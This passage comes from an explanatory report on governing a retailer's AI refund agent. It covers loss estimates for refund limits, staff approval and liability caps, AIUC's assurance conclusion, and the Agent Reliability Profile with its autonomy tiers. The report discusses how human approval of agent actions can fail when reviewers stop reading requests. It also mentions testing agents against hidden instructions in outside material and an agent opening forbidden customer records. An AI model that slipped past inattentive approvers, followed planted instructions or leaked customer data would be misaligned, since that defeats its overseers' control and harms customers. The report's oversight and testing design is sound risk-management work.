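The retailer could lower the refund limit, require staff approval before the agent opens sensitive data, or negotiate a higher liability cap. The table gives the expected yearly loss after recovery, excluding the cost of these measures. The percentages are the chance of a leak if the retailer takes none of them.

| Response | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | Loss in a leak year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
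| None | $124,500 | $165,000 | $345,000 | $4.62 million |
| Refund limit of $100 | $74,500 | $115,000 | $295,000 | $4.57 million |
| Approval for sensitive data | $120,900 | $129,000 | $165,000 | $4.62 million |
| Liability cap of $2 million | $123,000 | $150,000 | $270,000 | $3.12 million |

**Lowering the refund limit** makes refund errors smaller but has no effect on leaks. With the $100 limit from the earlier example, the average wrong refund costs $70, which saves $50,000 a year. But if 4% of conversations involve larger claims, staff must check 40,000 a year, so the lower limit saves money only if each check costs less than $1.25.

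A cap on total refunds per day may be a better trade-off. AIUC suggests that institutions track the maximum value and speed of the transactions an agent can make, and how long it takes to detect and reverse errors. With a limit of $200 per conversation and about 2,740 conversations a day, the refund agent could pay out up to about $548,000 a day. If honest refunds are normally $30,000 a day, a daily cap of $50,000 would limit the losses from a faulty update or a popular scam, and staff would need to step in only on unusual days.

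**Requiring approval for sensitive data** makes a leak less likely. If staff stop four leaks in five, as in the table, approval saves less than the lower refund limit does when the chance of a leak is 1%, but more when it is above about 1.4%.

The assumption that staff stop four in five needs checking, because people who approve requests all day may stop reading them. Hsu and colleagues suggest looking at how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a request. They also describe testing reviewers directly by planting harmless but clearly wrong requests, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the retailer's staff caught 80 out of 100, the 95% interval for their catch rate would run from about 71% to 87%. If they caught only 10, and leaks were equally hard to spot, requiring approval would reduce a 1% chance of a leak only to 0.9%.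 If the agent doesn't need the data, removing its access is safer than asking someone to approve each use.

**Raising the liability cap** mainly changes who pays. With a cap of $2 million, the chance of a leak is still 1%, and the expected loss falls by only $15,000. The loss in a leak year falls by $1.5 million, which could decide whether the retailer survives. The vendor's insurance policy has a limit of $1 million, so the vendor would have to pay the other $1 million itself. The retailer should therefore ask the vendor to raise its insurance limit along with the cap. A higher cap might also make the vendor more careful, but nobody has measured how much.

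In a framework for bank examiners, the American banking regulator OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure increase, however sophisticated the technology is. It notes that a simple agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. On that principle, the retailer should deal with database access first, since a leak costs as much as about 42,000 wrong refunds. The retailer can then negotiate over who pays for the remaining risk.

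### The assurance conclusion AIUC proposed

Someone at the retailer has to turn all this into a decision. In July 2026, AIUC proposed to the Financial Stability Board that financial institutions end their review of an important or high-risk AI system with a written "deployment-specific assurance conclusion". For the refund agent, it might contain:

- the system assessed and its approved limits: the current model version, refunds up to $200, and other customers' records only with staff approval
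- the evidence: the certificate, the latest retest and 5 failures in 5,000 tests
- findings and limitations: no measured leak probability, and few disputed refunds in the tests
- residual risks: about $120,000 a year in wrong refunds, possibly $252,000, and about $4.5 million after recovery if there is a leak
- conditions of approval: weekly checks of random conversations, and planted requests to test the staff who give approval
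- the person accountable for the decision: the head of customer service
- changes that require a new assessment: a new model, a new tool or a higher refund limit

AIUC describes several layers of review. The owner of the deployment makes the case for it, and a team separate from development and operation challenges the tests, thresholds and risk rating. Internal audit then examines whether the controls are suitable and working. An outside assessor joins if, for example, the institution lacks the expertise or independence to do the review itself. A small retailer without an audit department can at least have someone who did not choose the agent look for reasons to reject it.

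Unlike a certificate from the vendor, this document covers the agent as the buyer will run it, and the decision can be to restrict the agent or not deploy it. AIUC asked the board to include a case study of a deployment that an institution restricted, delayed or rejected because the evidence was too weak. This is sensible because examples of approvals don't show how strong the evidence must be.

The main weakness is that AIUC doesn't prescribe how to express residual risk, so a reviewer could complete the form by writing "moderate" without estimating anything. The retailer should insist on amounts of money and state which of them are based on guesses. AIUC also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence", and this applies equally to relying on AIUC.

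AIUC made the proposal in a comment on draft guidance. The board set out its guidance for financial institutions in October, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). A retailer outside the financial sector can use AIUC's list as a template.

### The Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu and colleagues propose a more standardised document, the Agent Reliability Profile, in a working draft dated September 2026. The draft comes from an MLCommons group that includes several banks and has Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, as a co-chair. According to MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), risk managers and regulators have little they can compare, because AI providers cite their own evaluations and each institution builds its own tests. The group wants to solve this problem. MLCommons also argues that a limited claim about stated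 conditions is much more useful than a general statement that a system is "safe".

A Profile makes such a claim about one deployment, namely that it works reliably within a boundary with four parts:

- its autonomy tier, which depends on what the agent does alone and what happens when it can't continue
- its operating domain, such as the task, data, customers, country and cost of failure
- the types of action it may and may not take, from a list of 12 that runs from reading data to creating other agents
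- its controls, from a catalogue of 55

The Profile also records where each piece of evidence came from, when the claim expires and which changes void it. It sets minimum results, called floors, that good results elsewhere cannot offset. A refund agent that tried to open a forbidden record could fail for that alone, even if all its refunds were accurate.

The tiers range from T0 to T4, with a separate status for agents whose boundaries are unclear. The examples in the last column are invented:

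| Tier | What the agent does | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the task | Suggests whether a refund is due |
| T1 | Helps with single actions when a person asks | Drafts one reply for an employee |
| T2 | Does a task in several steps, with a person approving each important action | Prepares refunds that staff approve |
| T3 | Does the whole task and asks for help when unsure or when a set trigger occurs | Pays routine refunds and passes disputes to staff |
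| T4 | Acts without approval, while software blocks anything outside its limits | Pays up to $200, with a block on larger amounts |
| U | Has no clear boundary or fallback | Has access to payments that nobody has documented |

A higher tier isn't necessarily more dangerous. Hsu and colleagues argue that a T4 agent with well-tested limits may be safer than a T3 agent that depends on an inattentive person. They also classify agents by what happens in practice, so a supposed T2 agent counts as T3 if staff approve every refund without reading it.

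The strength of the evidence is rated on its own scale. At Level 1, the institution compiles its documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. Each of the four parts of the boundary gets a level, and the lowest is the headline level. If an outside firm had verified the refund agent's controls but the retailer had only described the agent's operating domain, the Profile would be Level 1. This prevents one impressive test from making the whole claim look well supported. An agent can also be tested on a shared benchmark with hidden scenarios, which makes its results comparable with other agents' but adds no assurance about how it behaves in live use.

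The Profile's short validity period would also help buyers. In Hsu and colleagues' two worked examples, a coding agent and an agent that reviews financial crime alerts, the Profile lasts one month or until a material change, whichever comes first, whereas an AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months.

For the retailer, the biggest gap is the data leak. The Profile's tests include hidden instructions in outside material, and the Profile records how sensitive the agent's data is. But Hsu and colleagues leave it to other frameworks to judge whether cybersecurity is adequate, and their ranking of actions leaves out data theft through security flaws. A Profile could therefore provide strong evidence about wrong refunds but much weaker evidence about the $5 million loss from a leak. It also reports its measurements separately rather than converting them into an expected loss, so the retailer would still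 have to calculate that.

Nobody seems to have published a trial of the Profile. Hsu and colleagues plan first to find out whether two institutions would describe the same deployment in the same words. Institutions would then complete Level 1 Profiles for real agents and measure the effort, and the project could stop there if the Profiles took too much effort or didn't help anyone decide. Level 2 tests would follow, and Hsu and colleagues would consider them a success if they surprised the institutions, for example by finding that an agent had broader permissions than its written policy allowed. Their open questions include how consistently reviewers can assign the tiers and which measurements best predict real incidents.

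Although no one has tried the format yet, the retailer could use it to write down that the agent pays refunds of up to $200 without approval, handles only orders from the retailer's own website, and opens other customers' records only after an employee agrees. It can then ask the vendor which parts of that description the certificate, the score and the 5,000 tests covered.
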